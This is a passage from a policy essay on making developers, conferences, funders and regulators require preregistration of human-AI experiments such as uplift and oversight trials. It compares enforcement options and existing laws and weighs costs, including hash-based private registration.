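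If a similar rule is written for AI research, someone needs the time to enforce it. A letter can be enough to get people to comply, but even a large fine has little force if nobody expects to pay it. The rule also needs a scope that staff can apply quickly. Medical law will not replace such a rule, because most studies on ClinicalTrials.gov, including behavioural studies, fall outside the 2007 law, as *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* explains. An experiment on whether people catch a chatbot's mistakes would ordinarily fall outside it too.

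### Conferences and journals

Six kinds of institution could require registration for human-AI experiments:

| Possible enforcer | What it asks for now | What it could refuse | What would escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning conferences | At NeurIPS, mainly participants' instructions and pay | The paper | Preprints and company model reports |
| Medical journals | Registration, if the study measures health | The paper | Most oversight, uplift and persuasion studies |
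| Funders | In some programmes, a plan for reproducibility | The grant or its last instalment | Trials that companies pay for themselves |
| Ethics boards | Protection for participants | Permission to start | Many internal company trials |
| Government AI institutes | Good practice in automated tests | Their endorsement of a result | Companies that do not work with them |
| Developers | Whatever their own policies specify | Use of a trial in a release decision | Anything the company exempts |

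According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, NeurIPS has changed authors' habits before by introducing a reproducibility checklist in 2019 and a statement on social consequences in 2020, both of which other leading conferences later adopted. They want NeurIPS to add five questions for papers that make safety claims about the most capable models. Most authors would need only minutes to answer that their paper makes no such claim, while the others might need several hours to list their claims and evidence. The conference could start asking these questions in a year without a confidential panel, and could later reject papers whose authors demanded secrecy without a good-faith reason.

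None of the five questions is about whether the authors fixed a plan before they collected data. NeurIPS could add a sixth question to ask for a dated registration or a statement that none exists. It could still accept unregistered studies but require their authors to label the analyses exploratory.

Vishwarupe and colleagues handle the problem of scope well. Their rules would apply to any paper that reports testing a model for weapons uplift, autonomous cyberattacks, self-replication or strategic deception, whatever the paper concludes. A reviewer could usually tell from the text whether a paper qualifies, without the confidential documents that FDA staff need. But many oversight experiments, such as the debate study by Carro and colleagues, might not qualify, so a registration rule would need a wider trigger, such as "any experiment that measures what people do with an AI system", which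 would be just as easy to apply.

Companies could avoid the rules by not submitting papers. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies send their most significant technical work to NeurIPS because peer review gives it a legitimacy that a corporate report lacks. This argument is plausible for a new training method, but less so for an uplift trial, which a company can publish in its own model report.

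Journals have the same power and limit. The medical editors' rule covers only health studies, but general science journals that publish persuasion experiments could extend it to any randomized study of people using AI. They would have to announce the change well ahead, as the medical editors did.

### Funders and ethics boards

A funder can influence a study before it begins and keep some influence until the end, for instance by withholding the last payment until the team posts its results. Navaie notes that some grant programmes already ask for reproducibility plans. He also suggests that funders spend 5% to 10% of their safety research budgets on outside teams that try to refute prominent claims. With a $10 million budget, that share would cover participants' basic pay for between five and eleven studies the size of Recchia's second one. The audit of NIH suggests that before setting a condition,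 a funder should decide who will check compliance with it.

Ethics boards review studies before they start, so they could catch unregistered ones, but their purpose is to protect participants. People who judge answers on a screen face little risk, so a board may review such a study only briefly. For example, the board at the organisation behind Paskov and colleagues' interviews judged that project exempt. The form that researchers fill in even for exempt studies would therefore have to require a registration number.

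Company trials are harder to cover through ethics review. US federal rules on such review mainly apply to research that uses federal money or supports an application to sell a medical product. A company that tests its own chatbot with its own money may not need an ethics board's approval.

### Government institutes and developers

Government AI institutes can store sensitive plans securely, which journals and funders usually can't. Vaccaro and colleagues want them to hold protocols for dangerous studies. An institute could also refuse to endorse a company's trial unless the company had submitted its plan beforehand. But much of the institutes' testing depends on companies' cooperation, so a company could avoid this condition by declining to work with them. Institutes also run their own studies, and another body would need to hold those plans.

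A developer could commit to not using unregistered trials in release decisions, and could require registration in its contracts with the firms that run its trials. Companies' current commitments are mostly about what they disclose afterwards. For example, according to Vishwarupe and colleagues, Anthropic promises in its April 2026 policy to publish risk reports with as few redactions as possible and to give outside reviewers private versions.

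Voluntary disclosure has not been improving steadily. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which companies scored an average of 40 out of 100 and leading developers scored lower than the year before. A practitioner cited by Paskov said a contract can guarantee a team's right to publish, but independent researchers who depend on a company for access to its model may be in a weak position to negotiate one.

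### What laws and official guidance require

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols" that reflect the state of the art. The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for these models requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*. An evaluation is internally valid if it supports its conclusion about the model tested, and externally valid if that conclusion also holds outside the test.

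Navaie compares the code with his own proposals and lists preregistration among the duties he would add. Regulators may still be able to ask for it. If registration became normal in careful uplift trials, a company would struggle to describe an unregistered trial as state of the art.

According to Paskov and colleagues, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report safety evaluations publicly. Such reporting differs from registration because a company can report a result in full without showing when it chose the outcome or the threshold. SB 53 also requires the largest developers to publish a general framework for handling catastrophic risks, but this does not commit them to a sample size or main analysis for a particular trial.

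The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a widely used framework for managing AI risks. Navaie finds that organisations can comply with both this framework and the international management standard ISO 42001 without preregistering anything. NIST has also drafted guidance on evaluating language models, AI 800-2. The international network, whose ten members include the EU, Britain and the United States, based its guidance partly on that document.

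The network's guidance comes closest to asking for a plan. It says evaluators should decide what an evaluation is for before they develop or run it, and define precisely in advance what they are measuring. If they adjust prompts or scoring rules after seeing early results, they should record each change, the reason for it and its effect. Such a log would reveal the private prompt-tuning that Vaccaro worries about. But evaluators keep these records themselves and state the evaluation's purpose in the final report, so outsiders would have no dated copy of the plan from before the test.

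The guidance also covers only automated tests, not red-teaming or human uplift studies, and refers readers to the research organisation RAND for advice on uplift. Therefore, none of these official documents seems to require a public, dated plan for an experiment with human participants.

### The costs of a mandate

Filing a registration adds little delay, but requiring approval of each plan could hold up a study until the company had replaced the model. The shortest useful registration would specify the AI system, the exact primary outcome, the number of participants and the main analysis.

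Rerunning a study on a newer model is much more expensive than registering it. One of Paskov's practitioners complained that reviewers ask why a team did not try another model, even though doing so would mean recruiting new participants. A mandate should not require reruns on newer models. If a team does repeat a trial, the mandate could let it reuse its plan with a dated note naming the new model, so that the second registration takes minutes.

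Medicine gives some idea of the administrative burden. In the survey by Keyes and colleagues, the median university used the equivalent of half a full-time post to support registration and results reporting for all its trials. Institutions with fewer than 100 registered studies used 5% of a post, or about two hours a week. These figures exclude the time researchers spend on their own entries, and small AI safety groups often have no administrator. Navaie warns that new duties could favour large organisations, and proposes shared testing tools, help with preparing files, and computing credits for outside teams that check results.

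Researchers may also learn to satisfy a rule without changing how they work. Navaie's main remedy is to check a random sample of papers and publish the totals. Suppose a conference receives 100 papers a year that fall under the rule and compares 10 of them with their registrations. This would take 10 to 70 hours if each paper took the one to seven hours that COMPare needed per trial. An author with five such papers would have a 41% chance of at least one check.

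Nobody knows whether this would make AI safety research more reliable. Navaie calls his code a proposal that others have not yet validated, and suggests that a conference or funder try it on one group of projects and compare them with another group under the old rules. That seems wise, since the medical evidence on registration is mixed.

The first company to disclose its trials may put itself at a disadvantage. If one developer registers an uplift trial and reports a worrying result while its competitors publish nothing, its model may look like the most dangerous on the market. It also pays for outside checks that its competitors avoid. Navaie regards this as a coordination problem, which conferences, funders or regulators could solve by imposing the same duty on everyone. Government buyers could help by asking for registered evidence before they purchase a system.

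A private registration would remove part of the disadvantage. The company runs its plan through a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short code that changes if even one character of the file changes. It publishes the code before the trial and the plan afterwards. Anyone can then repeat the calculation to check that the company did not alter the plan.

This proves that the plan existed, but not that it was the only one. A company could publish codes for 20 plans with different primary outcomes and reveal the one that matched its results, or reveal none. Filing the plans with a government institute would prevent this if the institute announced how many trials each company had registered and when each plan would become public.

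A mandate could also apply only to studies that support a decision to release a model, which would spare most academic experiments. But a company could wait for a trial's result before deciding whether the trial counted as support. Regulators could prevent this by letting companies cite a trial as evidence of safety only if they had registered it before recruiting anyone. Evidence of danger from an unregistered trial would still count. Companies would then have a reason to register any trial that might turn out well, and the registry entry would remain if the trial turned out badly.
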